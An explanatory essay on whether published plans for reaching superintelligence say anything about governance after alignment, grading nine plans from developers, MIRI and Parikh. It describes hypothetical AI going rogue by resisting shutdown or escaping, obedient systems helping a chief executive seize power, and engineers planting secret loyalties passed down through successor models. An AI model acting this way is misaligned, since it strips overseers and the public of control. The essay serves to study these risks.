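# The missing endgame in plans that stop at safely built superintelligence

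## What alignment settles and what it leaves open

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Researchers and companies that expect it to arrive have published transition plans for getting from today's AI to superintelligence without catastrophe. Most of these plans depend on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them. A common complaint is that the plans end too early. They cover how to build a superintelligence without losing control of it, but include little about the endgame, meaning what happens once an aligned superintelligence exists.

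Judging that complaint requires being clear about what "alignment" means, because people use the word for several different achievements. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines superintelligence as AI that is far better than any human expert at everything where there is room to be better, which excludes games like tic-tac-toe. A system that only just meets this definition qualifies, even if more powerful systems could be built. Companies and states are arguably already superhuman at some things, but not at everything. In an example Carlsmith borrows from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, if all of Microsoft had played Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2000, it would probably have done little better than its best single player.

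### Doing what someone wants and doing what is good

The narrower kind of alignment is intent alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This definition concerns A's motives, so an aligned AI can still make mistakes. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges, A is mistaken but still aligned. An aligned AI can also make moral mistakes, and Christiano explicitly sets aside the problem of working out what is right.

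Value alignment goes beyond intended behavior and requires an AI to pursue good ends in its own right, even where its operator's instructions differ. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* contrasts an AI that behaves as intended with one that acts "in accordance with my values". The word "my" leaves open whose values the AI should follow.

There are other possible targets for alignment. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, separates following instructions to the letter from grasping the intention behind them, and warns that even a clearly expressed intention may be faulty. Preferences are no safer a guide. *Position* (2024), a paper on human-AI alignment that draws on Gabriel's list, points out that people prefer things that harm them and have preferences about how other people should live. These targets also overlap in practice. An operator could tell an intent-aligned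 system to do what is best for everyone, and the system would then need a good grasp of values to obey. Intent alignment and value alignment differ when the operator wants something bad, because an intent-aligned system would help.

### What counts as solving the problem

Carlsmith defines "solving alignment" narrowly. He calls an AI rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown or trying to escape its operating environment. If enough AIs do this and nobody corrects it, they gain power over the world, and people are killed or lose their say in how it is run. Solving alignment means avoiding that outcome while building superintelligent agents, being able to draw out their useful abilities safely, and gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligence.

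Carlsmith's condition requires only "access", so somebody must be able to use the system to cure cancer but need not do so. He accepts that the condition would still hold if a totalitarian regime used superintelligence mainly for bad ends. His definition of going rogue is just as narrow. If a dictator put an AI general in charge of the army, the general would not go rogue by invading a neighbour as the dictator intended, but it would if it refused to give the army back.

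Carlsmith defines the problem narrowly on purpose. He chose not to adopt several stricter standards, including permanent safety from loss of control and what he calls complete alignment, where AIs fully share the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. This is partly to keep the subject technical, since, as he puts it, "aligning your superintelligence is one thing, doing stuff with it is another". He also argues that whoever solves the narrow problem gains safe, superintelligent help with the wider ones, including governance and hard ethical choices, and he is wary of any attempt to solve the whole future in advance. He says that solving the problem in his sense is very far from enough. The complaint about missing endgames therefore has little force against Carlsmith, and more against anyone who assumes that a good future follows once alignment is solved.

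### Three questions

Christiano's one-line definition shows where the gaps are. It has a place for H, and no rule about who should fill it. It takes what H wants as given. And it makes no provision for the case where H wanted the wrong thing and a very capable system has already brought it about. So an endgame has to answer three questions:

- Who directs the system?
- How do people settle what it should aim for?
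- How do they avoid mistakes that nobody can reverse?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. A legitimate, well-meaning world body could direct the system and still choose its aims in a hurry. A careful process for choosing aims could still lead to an irreversible decision.

The worry about irreversible mistakes is largely about lock-in, in which certain values, rulers or rules become impossible or very hard to change for a very long time. The philosopher William MacAskill notes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that defining lock-in as a state society cannot leave excludes some of the central cases, where rulers could change course but never will. The best definition he knows comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. On their account, a feature of the world locks in at some moment if its long-run outcome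 was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have any real chance afterwards. This definition allows for later change. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after aligned superintelligence, its government might change a great deal over the centuries, but the event that decided between the two countries could still count as lock-in.

### An obedient superintelligence and its owner

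Suppose a company owns a perfectly obedient superintelligence that never schemes, never misreads an order, and stops when its operator tells it to. By Carlsmith's standard, the company has solved the alignment problem.

The chief executive might order the system to cure diseases, or to replace the staff and then build successors that are secretly loyal to the chief executive. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how small groups could use AI to seize power, describes this second path, in which each generation of systems passes the loyalty on to the next until secretly loyal AI is running in the armed forces. The early steps can look innocent. In one of the report's scenarios, a company trains an AI to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but management persuades them that these would harm productivity. The AI then complies with orders that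 are unethical but legal, including an order to put secret loyalties into the next model.

Suppose the board finds out and orders the system to stop. Even if the system is perfectly obedient, whose order wins depends on whom the builders chose as its operator. If they chose the chief executive, the board can vote for a dismissal, but the system may help the chief executive fight the vote. If they chose the board, a handful of directors holds the same power, and a majority of them can use it as they like. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research had mostly concerned a single operator, partly because even that case was technically hard.

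The government may demand the system too, with a better claim to speak for the public. It could order the system to improve public services, but also to conduct surveillance, spread propaganda and target opponents. Forethought describes military robots whose makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, so they carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. Even dictators have so far needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse, and an obedient AI workforce would remove that check.

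A rival state could steal a copy of an aligned system, and the copy would serve its new operator as faithfully as it served the old one. Or the rival could build its own system and order an attack. Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects the first aligned systems to take orders, because the people running AI projects like power and prefer their own values to humanity's average. As more groups acquire such systems, each faces something like a prisoner's dilemma played once, where whoever strikes first probably wins and the most ruthless owner is the most likely to strike. One commenter replied that the argument undercuts itself, because if a first strike can win, a well-meaning early owner can also act first and stop the spread. Herd answered that such an act could succeed and still be bloody, and that more ethical people would tend to hold back. This is plausible, but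 it is a guess about how a few people would behave in a situation nobody has faced.

In all four cases the system is perfectly aligned. Who directs it depends on ownership, law, theft or speed, and it aims for whatever that person or group wants. Intent alignment does help with irreversible mistakes, since the operator can countermand an order, but only if the operator notices the mistake and wants to undo it. A coup leader who has replaced every soldier with a loyal machine won't order the machines to undo the coup, and nobody else can.

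Sources differ on how worried to be. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that plausibly no human can be trusted with so much power, and that many current alignment techniques probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse even as they lower the risk of AI takeover. They think this trade-off depends on circumstances and that an alignment method could in principle avoid it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more guarded, arguing that concentrated power alone does not establish that catastrophe will follow, and that anyone predicting catastrophe has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Forethought also expects pressure on developers to make AI systems respect the law, and thinks that countermeasures begun now could make the risk of coups very low. The example shows that something other than intent alignment has to prevent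 tyranny, not that tyranny will happen.

### A system with good values of its own

If the company instead builds a value-aligned system, the system refuses to help anyone carry out a coup. This is an improvement, and it changes which questions remain open.

With a value-aligned system, the question of who directs it becomes one of who chose its values, and when. *Position* treats values as the best available target and lists the same two difficulties that Gabriel's work raises: which values or principles to specify, and which group of people selects them. The choice also comes earlier, because an operator can change an obedient system's goal at any time, while the makers of a value-aligned system have to build in the values or some method for finding them. Current practice gives them little guidance. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that alignment work rarely separates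 deep moral commitments from surface preferences, and that even the popular goal of "helpful, honest, and harmless" AI leaves much unspecified.

Irreversible mistakes become a more serious problem. Another commenter on Herd's essay objected to value alignment because, if the values are wrong, there may be little anyone can do afterwards, and even good values will have unforeseen side effects, as the industrial revolution did with climate change. The usual remedy is corrigibility, which means that an agent cooperates with correction, including shutdown and changes to its goals, even when it has incentives to resist. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares this to a constitutional limit, under which the more capable party accepts that others can narrow or revoke its mandate. Researchers don't yet know whether corrigibility can be built into a system capable enough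 to resist correction. A corrigible system also needs someone with the authority to correct it, which again raises the question of who directs it.

Some theorists have wanted AI with exactly the right values because they expected correction to be impossible. They think a superintelligence will pursue its long-term goals to the extreme and resist every attempt to change them, so a small error in those goals ruins the future. Carlsmith does not assume any of this. He thinks that limits on what an AI can do, and built-in constraints such as a rule against lying, can probably help, and he doubts that human values are so fragile. If he is right, people can leave more of the choice of aims open when they build the system.

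### The governance problem and the demand for an endgame

*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that solving intent alignment alone would not reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent catastrophe) enough, and might increase it. It proposes aligning AI with values that societies choose democratically.

A different version of the complaint applies even when the people in charge are kind. An aligned superintelligence is only as good as its operator's wishes, and getting the operator to wish for the right things is a task of its own, the governance problem. The chance of a great future is then roughly a product:

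P(great future) = P(humanity survives until powerful AI) × P(the AI is aligned) × P(people use it well)

Each factor is a probability that depends on the earlier ones having come out well. With made-up values of 0.9, 0.8 (alignment) and 0.25 (good use), the product is 0.18. Perfect alignment would raise it only to 0.225, while doubling the chance of good use would raise it to 0.36.

Even decent people might use a safely built superintelligence badly. Most people would probably accept an offer of ten billion years of life on Earth, with nearly everyone living better than anyone has so far, on condition that humanity never uses resources from outside the solar system. If a great many flourishing worlds are worth vastly more than one, they would be giving up almost all the value they could have had. That conclusion depends heavily on value adding up across worlds, and someone who doesn't think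 it does will see much less to regret. Either way, people don't have to choose humanity's final goal on the day superintelligence arrives, but they do have to choose a way of deciding on it, and a poor choice there can rule out the better options.

Strategists have argued that the field of AI governance likewise needs a theory of victory, a military term for a desired outcome and a route to it. The outcome should be existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent catastrophe is very low and stays low. Even small risks add up if they persist. At a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 500 is under 1 per cent. The outcome should also keep humanity's options open, and the route should be plausible, give practical guidance, and hold up across different assumptions about how AI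 develops.

Three candidate endgames show how hard it is to find a good one. An indefinite international moratorium on AI beyond some threshold keeps options open, but it needs unprecedented cooperation among states with strong reasons to cheat. Defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, conflicts with commercial incentives, and it is hard to tell in advance which technologies will protect. The third is an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that stops anyone else from building a dangerous rival. A partial precedent is Bertrand Russell's proposal, shortly after Hiroshima, that the United States use its temporary nuclear monopoly to impose disarmament on other countries. A leviathan could enforce what a treaty cannot, but someone would have to decide who builds it, whose interests it serves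 and how to change course if its makers got it wrong.

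## What published plans say happens after alignment

William MacAskill wrote in Forethought's *Viatopia* (7 January 2026) that "almost no one has articulated" a positive picture of life after superintelligence, and that hardly anybody was asking what would follow if the companies racing to build it succeeded. He thinks this is dangerous because the change will be too large and too fast for society to adapt as it goes. Without some idea of what to aim for, people will get whatever markets and rivalry between states produce, and he sees little reason to expect that outcome to be nearly as good as it could be.

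Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how superintelligence might arrive, that very few people had tried to describe any plausible path through its development. In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh knew of two public efforts to plan AI governance many steps ahead, one by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Participants at one AI safety summit broadly agreed that the risks from aligned AI, such as a permanent authoritarian regime, deserve far more attention than they get.

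To check the charge, one can put the three questions to each plan: who directs the superintelligence, how people settle its aims, and how they avoid irreversible mistakes. Each answer gets one of four grades:

- Silent: the plan has no answer that applies once aligned superintelligence exists.
- Later decider: the plan leaves the question to some future person or institution.
- Procedure: the plan gives a method for settling the question.
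- Outcome: the plan gives the answer itself.

Safety measures that apply only on the way to superintelligence don't count as plans for what happens after alignment. The grades measure how specific a plan is, not how good it is. MacAskill opposes designing a final society now, because so many past utopias look dystopian today.

The test includes nine plans. Four are documents from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and a researcher at Anthropic. They cover the three developers with the best safety grades and MIRI's proposal to stop them all. The other five are the types of strategy that Parikh describes, which cover the main routes open to governments. The plans' grades are this report's own judgments, and a stricter reader could lower several of them.

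### The developers

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, described what a leading developer would need to do for broadly superhuman AI to go well. The essay draws on internal discussions but does not commit Anthropic to anything, and Bowman expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few of its major points.

Bowman divides the work into three periods. The first lasts until AI can replace people in any job they could do remotely, including AI research. The second covers systems at about that level, which help with the remaining safety research. In the third, the best systems are broadly superhuman and act too fast, and perhaps too strangely, for people to follow. He lists nineteen goals for the first period and six for the second, ranging from protecting trained models against theft by foreign states to working out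 how to treat AI systems that might have interests of their own. He lists none for the third and says he hopes not to have any.

Bowman leaves this gap deliberately. He expects that by then governments and other important organizations will be so heavily involved that Anthropic will have few major decisions left to make, and that AI will be better than people at any remaining safety research. If Anthropic still has such decisions to make, he thinks it should help pass them to institutions or processes with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well, some of which may not exist yet. He is also reluctant to settle ethical questions inside the company. He calls the question of what counts as harmless behavior deeply thorny and would rather rely on an outside consensus.

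So Bowman leaves it to later institutions to decide who directs the system and what it should aim for. He would also hand over decisions about the new systems' safety mechanisms, and with them the question of irreversible mistakes. It is much less clear how these institutions would come to exist. Elsewhere in the essay, he says the field urgently needs trusted outside organizations to judge safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. He thinks Anthropic can do very little to create them, because they must be independent of the companies they judge. A company that tried to found the institution that decides what superintelligence is for would have the same conflict of interest on a much larger scale. To prepare, Bowman suggests that shortly before the third period, developers should release tools that help people make high-stakes decisions, for instance by improving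 forecasts or helping groups reach consensus.

Bowman's plan also relied on a commitment to pause that has since weakened. He thinks people are unlikely to recover from major errors in the third period, so developers have to prevent them earlier. In 2024, Anthropic's policy was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of leading AI companies, Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors do, and now promises to delay as needed only while it believes it has a significant lead. Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of its policy that it would put development on hold, and in the second that it might. The third version contains no such commitment. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

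In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all supported being able to pause AI development, on the condition that several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. As the Future of Life Institute points out, they have not defined what would trigger a pause, what would lift it, or who would decide either. So it is unsettled who decides even for a step that comes well before superintelligence.

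Google DeepMind's safety team published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the team places at roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults, well short of superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute, the paper sorts risks into four areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and addresses the technical side of the first two. To prevent misuse, the team would identify dangerous capabilities early and restrict access to them. Against misalignment, it proposes two lines of defense, one inside the model and one in the system around it. Developers would then decide whether to deploy a model using a safety case, which argues either that the model cannot do the harm in question or that they would catch it misbehaving.

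Questions about who holds power belong mainly to structural risks, which come from the way people, organizations and AI systems interact rather than from a single bad system or user. The team chose not to focus on those risks, and this narrower stated scope is the only reason the paper doesn't address any of the three questions.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) comes closer to addressing what happens after alignment. It offers ideas for spreading opportunity and prosperity and for building resilient institutions, and argues that small policy updates won't be enough as the world moves toward superintelligence. According to The Decoder, it compares the coming shift to the Progressive Era and the New Deal, when the United States rewrote its social contract after industrialization. In *Surviving SuperIntelligence*, Koetsier identifies six areas in the proposals: broad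 access to AI tools, AI-powered public services, new ways to distribute the wealth that AI creates, mechanisms against dangerous concentrations of power, safety research, and global governance.

Two of these areas, concentration of power and global governance, bear on who directs a superintelligence. Koetsier also reports that OpenAI wants democratic input into how the technology develops, which bears on its aims. On irreversible mistakes, the Future of Life Institute credits the company with calling for global institutions that could slow development when needed. These proposals only name who would decide later, which is about as much as one could expect from ideas that OpenAI itself calls early and exploratory. They concentrate on how people would share the gains, which is a separate issue because someone can receive an income from a superintelligence and have no say in what it does. Koetsier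 also mentions a cynical reading, that OpenAI is managing its public image, though the company did ask for outside responses and received more than 400.

Anthropic has also published a constitution for its Claude models, which isn't graded here because it isn't a transition plan. Anthropic uses it to instruct the models to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The company also treats hard ethical questions as open and wants to avoid irreversible bets while they remain so. If the training works, the refusals would partly address the danger of a perfectly obedient system with a power-hungry owner. They would rule out some candidates for control, but someone else would still have to choose among the rest.

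### What the safety index asks of companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Seven experts graded nine companies in six domains. One domain, existential safety, has four indicators, including one on a company's strategy for catastrophic and existential risks.

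That indicator has three parts. The first is a credible technical plan to align and control AGI or superintelligence. The second is an explanation of how the company would manage the transition, including when it would halt. For the third, headed "Post-AGI Governance", companies should describe clearly how they would govern superintelligence or let society control it. They should also provide reliable protocols to stop insiders from using such systems to seize political power, and specify how they would prevent an extreme concentration of power and distribute the benefits if AI replaces human workers.

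The index covers the period after alignment, mainly who directs the system, but not how anyone would decide what a superintelligence should aim for. The institute includes the indicator partly because failures could be irreversible, but the only related requirement is for halting criteria, which apply earlier.

Little of the evidence the institute lists under this indicator concerns governance. The entry for Anthropic covers loss of control, the weakened promise to pause, and research into how models work internally. The entry for OpenAI includes a $7.5 million contribution to independent alignment research and the company's work on monitoring the written reasoning of its models. Two older statements come closest to addressing what happens after alignment. OpenAI said in 2023 that it wanted the benefits of AGI to be shared widely and fairly, and Meta argued in 2024 that open-source AI prevents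 the concentration of power. Meta has since said that it will have to be careful about what it releases openly.

Some relevant evidence comes from a different indicator, on internal monitoring. Anthropic has promised that once its systems reach a certain level at automating research, it will log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behavior by employees and AI systems. That could catch an engineer who plants a secret loyalty in a model. But the company presents several stricter controls only as recommendations for the whole industry. One is to enforce internal usage rules against everyone, including the chief executive, who is the main threat in some accounts of an AI-assisted coup.

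Anthropic and OpenAI received the best grades for existential safety, a D+ each. Google DeepMind got a D and the other six companies failed. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no public strategy for existential risk, and Z.ai told the institute that it has one but keeps it internal. The grades are weak evidence about endgames in particular, because reviewers give one grade for the whole domain, with no fixed weights, and comment mostly on control. The indicator also excludes documents that mainly advise governments and other outsiders. This seems to exclude OpenAI's industrial policy ideas, one of the few documents in which a company discusses society after superintelligence.

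### A halt and what would end it

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of states to stop progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable.

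The agreement limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so developers had already exceeded the limit. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Because better algorithms could make AI more capable without larger training runs, states would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence or undermines verification.

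An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues expect other states with power or leverage over AI to join, but they want few parties to have a veto so that the agreement can adapt quickly. The halt would last until AI development can resume without catastrophic risks. Presumably the Council would judge when that is. This would make it a later decision-maker of a kind, but it would control the restart rather than the superintelligence. Two governments could then be deciding for everyone else. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some pathways to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more.

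The agreement's stated purpose is to forestall superintelligence, which leaves out what superintelligence should aim for and how to avoid irreversible mistakes once it exists. Scher and colleagues hope that the agreement can serve as an end goal for AI governance, and in that sense the halt is their endgame. They cite a public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that sets a wider condition. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Requiring public buy-in would give people some say in whether to build superintelligence, but not in what it should be used for.

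*A Narrow Path*, another plan built on a moratorium, calls for an eventual move to cooperative development, in which states jointly regulate AI and let trustworthy developers build it. This may be feasible, but a known difficulty is that if the moratorium stops research while chips keep improving, the first new systems after the halt will run on much faster hardware, and progress could be very sudden. The coalition would then have little time to answer questions it had put off for decades. A treaty that tracks chips, as MIRI's does, at least lets its members estimate how large that jump might be.

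### Where Parikh's five types stop

Parikh has three requirements for a good plan. Developers should build powerful AI safely and securely, geopolitical instability should stay low, and people should consider very high-stakes and irreversible actions carefully so that humanity goes on to flourish. The third is almost a requirement for an endgame. Parikh then tells a short story of success for each of five strategies and lists the conditions each would need, but the stories stop at different points.

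In the first story, dominance, the United States gains a decisive lead, for example by fully automating AI research. It uses the lead to make its systems safe, aligning them with "human values" without specifying whose. It shares limited capabilities with trusted allies and holds other countries back with economic rewards, sanctions and threats. The story ends with a stable American monopoly that gradually lets useful applications spread under strict supervision. This is a definite but worrying answer to who directs superintelligence. Parikh thinks the strategy makes most sense to someone who either trusts the dominant power to be much more benevolent than others or greatly fears what would happen if many people had powerful AI. The story also relies on the dominant power eventually sharing the benefits, through trade or altruism, though nothing would force it to and nobody could correct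 it.

Relinquishment is closer to MIRI's proposal. A series of near misses persuades governments and developers to agree on a temporary moratorium with clear criteria for what counts as safe enough. After several years of research bring breakthroughs, development resumes in phases, and advanced systems come into use with strong safeguards. The scenario ends there, just as the three questions become pressing. Parikh seems aware of the gap, because the conditions for success include ending the pause without destabilizing relations between states and distributing the benefits widely.

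Immunization takes defensive acceleration as its model. Society allows advanced AI and hardens itself against it with stronger infrastructure and AI that detects cyberattacks and dangerous pathogens. When someone does use AI to cause harm, the defenses contain the damage and people improve them. The scenario ends once catastrophic misuse has become practically unfeasible. Power stays with many people, which is the point of the strategy, and society tries to avoid irreversible mistakes by learning from each incident. This works only if every early incident is survivable and defense outpaces attack. The defenses are also built for attackers, so they would not stop a country from making a bad choice of its own accord, such as permanently fixing its present laws into its AI.

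Standardization relies on an international inspectorate, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that visits computing facilities and monitors training runs. Members jointly punish a mid-sized power that tries to cheat. Parikh also has in mind parts of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. The result is a stable order in which several countries develop AI in parallel and none can take a destabilizing step alone. Each state decides what its own systems do within common limits, so a treaty could work perfectly while every member used its AI to make its own government permanent. Enforcement also has to survive one country's unexpected leap in capabilities, which is hard if progress is fast.

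The fifth type, coproduction, goes furthest, with procedures, though limited ones, for all three questions. Several major powers build frontier AI together, on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the satellite consortium. All the partners have a say in development decisions, no member can rush deployment without consensus, and the economic benefits are shared according to agreements made in advance. The designers also draw on different cultures and languages so that the system doesn't favor one nation. The procedures barely cover people in countries outside the project, or what happens if the partners never reach consensus. The project also has to move fast enough to stay ahead of outsiders, but not so fast that a member with access to the model gets a chance to take it over.

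Parikh notes that countries can combine these strategies, for instance by using a moratorium as a bridge to an inspection regime or by running a joint project inside a dominant coalition. A joint project is an obvious candidate for what should follow MIRI's agreement, since a halt has no ending of its own and would give countries the time they need to set the project up. The partners would still have to agree on the purpose of what they build.

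### The count

| Plan | Who directs it? | What should it aim for? | How to avoid irreversible mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Checklist* | Later decider: legitimate institutions, perhaps new ones | Later decider: an outside consensus | Later decider: the same institutions |
| Google DeepMind's technical approach | Silent (outside its scope) | Silent (outside its scope) | Silent (outside its scope) |
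| OpenAI's industrial policy ideas | Later decider: public and global institutions | Later decider: democratic input | Later decider: global institutions that can slow development |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Later decider: the Executive Council, for the restart | Silent (outside its scope) | Silent (outside its scope) |
| Parikh: dominance | Outcome: the United States | Silent | Silent |
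| Parikh: relinquishment | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Parikh: immunization | Outcome: power stays dispersed | Silent | Procedure: layered defenses, improved after each incident |
| Parikh: standardization | Outcome: several states, within common limits | Silent | Procedure: inspections and joint sanctions |
| Parikh: coproduction | Procedure: shared governance | Procedure: partners' input into development | Procedure: deployment only by consensus |

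Of the 27 possible answers, 12 are missing, 7 name who will decide later, 5 give a procedure and 3 describe an outcome. All three outcomes are about who holds power. Six plans lack an answer on what a superintelligence should aim for, four lack one on irreversible mistakes, and only two lack one on who directs it.

Seven of the nine plans have at least one answer, so it is wrong to say that published plans ignore what happens after alignment. MacAskill's narrower claim, that almost nobody has set out a positive vision, is much better supported. No plan in the table describes what people would want a superintelligence to achieve, and only coproduction includes the start of a way to decide. The sample is small, and more than half of it consists of short sketches by one author. The result is starker without those sketches. The four remaining documents give no answer in five of twelve cases and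 in the other seven name someone to decide later, but none describes a procedure for deciding.

Scenarios can be more specific, because a story has to have an ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote a version of *AI 2027* that ends in a race, then added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises. There, development slows and an oversight committee ends up in charge of the most capable systems. This makes clear who directs them, but a small committee with an obedient superintelligence is also what a coup would need. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, so it is better evidence of what they found plausible than of what they would recommend. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that the AI Futures Project published a further scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026.

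Five of the twelve silent answers come from documents with a narrower stated purpose. Google DeepMind's covers technical work on misuse and misalignment, and MIRI's covers the design of a halt, so it would be unfair to fault either for leaving out a theory of the good society. The other seven come from Parikh's stories. These are omissions by Parikh's own standard, since one of the three requirements is careful handling of irreversible actions, but they are forgivable in what Parikh calls a stab at thinking the plans through.

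Every document leaves the decision about what superintelligence is for to someone else. Bowman expects governments to take over the big decisions from Anthropic, and OpenAI looks to public institutions and global governance. But the strategies for governments mostly end with a monopoly, a treaty or a safe restart, and they settle who may build superintelligence but not what it is for. Of the nine plans, only coproduction describes a body that could take over the decisions the companies want to give away, and that body doesn't exist yet.

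## The case for leaving the questions until later

A plan that stops at aligned superintelligence may stop there for good reasons. One defense is deferral, which means leaving a great decision unsettled now so that people can make it later with the help of aligned AI. Another is the piecemeal view, which comes from political philosophy and is much older than AI. Piecemeal reformers think people should fix the worst problems in front of them and never try to settle the shape of society, and they hope that no such great decision ever comes.

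### Alignment first

The argument for deferral is that if alignment fails, work on who governs or what to aim for would be wasted, because a misaligned superintelligence that kills people or takes power from them leaves nobody to decide those questions. If alignment succeeds, people will have far better advisers than anyone has today. On this argument, people should work on alignment now and put off lasting choices until that help arrives.

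This reasoning depends on alignment being less likely than good use, as the product of probabilities from the governance argument shows. In that example, alignment was likely (0.8) and good use was not (0.25), so raising the chance of good use helped more. Suppose instead that alignment has only a 0.3 chance, but that aligned AI would give such good advice that people would have a 0.9 chance of using it well. With the same 0.9 chance of surviving until powerful AI, the product starts at 0.24. Adding five percentage points to the chance of alignment raises it to 0.28, while adding five to the chance of good use raises it only to 0.26.

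The chance of a good outcome is the chance that alignment succeeds multiplied by the chance that things go well if it does. Raising the smaller of these by a given amount always helps more than raising the larger by the same amount. People who favor deferral tend to believe that alignment will probably fail but that things will probably go well if it succeeds, which favors working on alignment first. But it also matters how easily effort can raise each chance. If MacAskill is right that hardly anyone works on what comes after alignment, the first few people to do so might achieve a lot.

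Another argument for waiting is that people's morals may still improve. If the Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago, the world would still have slavery, and people today have no special reason to think their own morals are finished. Defenders of deferral conclude that whoever builds the first powerful systems must stop the world from destroying itself, and then leave the larger questions to a process that allows for moral growth, without imposing their own answers. An immediate worldwide vote on every aspect of the future wouldn't qualify, because it would lock in one generation's opinions.

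### A limited first system

Before MIRI proposed a halt, it had a plan of this kind for building advanced AI. In a fundraising document, MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that people can say very little with confidence about what that future looks like, and that anyone who rushes to lock in a version of it will probably make catastrophic mistakes, both in choosing the goal and in carrying it out. Humanity therefore first needs a stable period to gain the knowledge and judgment to choose well. This period closely resembles the long reflection, a proposed safe period for working out what humanity values before it makes irreversible choices.

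A stable period can begin only once the acute risk period ends, that is, once nobody can destroy the world with advanced AI. MIRI thought the most likely way to get there was to build a "minimal aligned AGI" and have it carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks. The developers would work as hard as they could on alignment but give the system only the capabilities the tasks required, since each extra capability makes alignment harder. A standard example of a limited task is putting two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate. Doing this safely would take extraordinary technical skill but hardly any understanding of what makes a life good.

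The task that ends the acute risk period would have to be more forceful than that, because it would have to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system. The usual example is destroying the world's advanced computer chips, though its inventor offers it only to show the scale required. Critics object that anyone able to do this becomes a kind of world government and would be strongly tempted to use the system for other things. Defenders reply that installing a final goal for the world straight away would take just as much control and leave less time to think about what future to aim for. They add that nobody has to prolong the stable period if good answers come quickly.

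This is a good reply to someone who wants to install the final goal at once, but it doesn't address the worry that no small group should have such power, even briefly. MIRI relied on the group's character, requiring a project with "trustworthy command" and a commitment to the common good. In 2017 it believed that no existing project met all its conditions. The treaty that MIRI's researchers now propose still puts safety first and leaves lasting choices for later, but states would create the stable period before anyone builds the system.

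### What Redwood Research would hand over

Putting the questions off also depends on AI being able to give the promised help. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* examines what that would take if developers had to rely on AI in a hurry, perhaps after only a few months of preparation. It warns that a rushed version would carry huge risks and strongly favors taking more time.

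Under full deference, AIs would do virtually all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors. They would also make the strategic decisions and manage outside dangers, such as rival AI projects and terrorists. Humans would keep the longer-run decisions that depend on values, including how to govern Earth and what to do with the resources of space. The AIs would remain corrigible to some group of people, or to a structure that people ultimately run, such as part of the United States government. This arrangement hands research and strategy to AIs. *AI 2040: Plan A* also includes a handoff, but Redwood Research would leave the endgame to humans.

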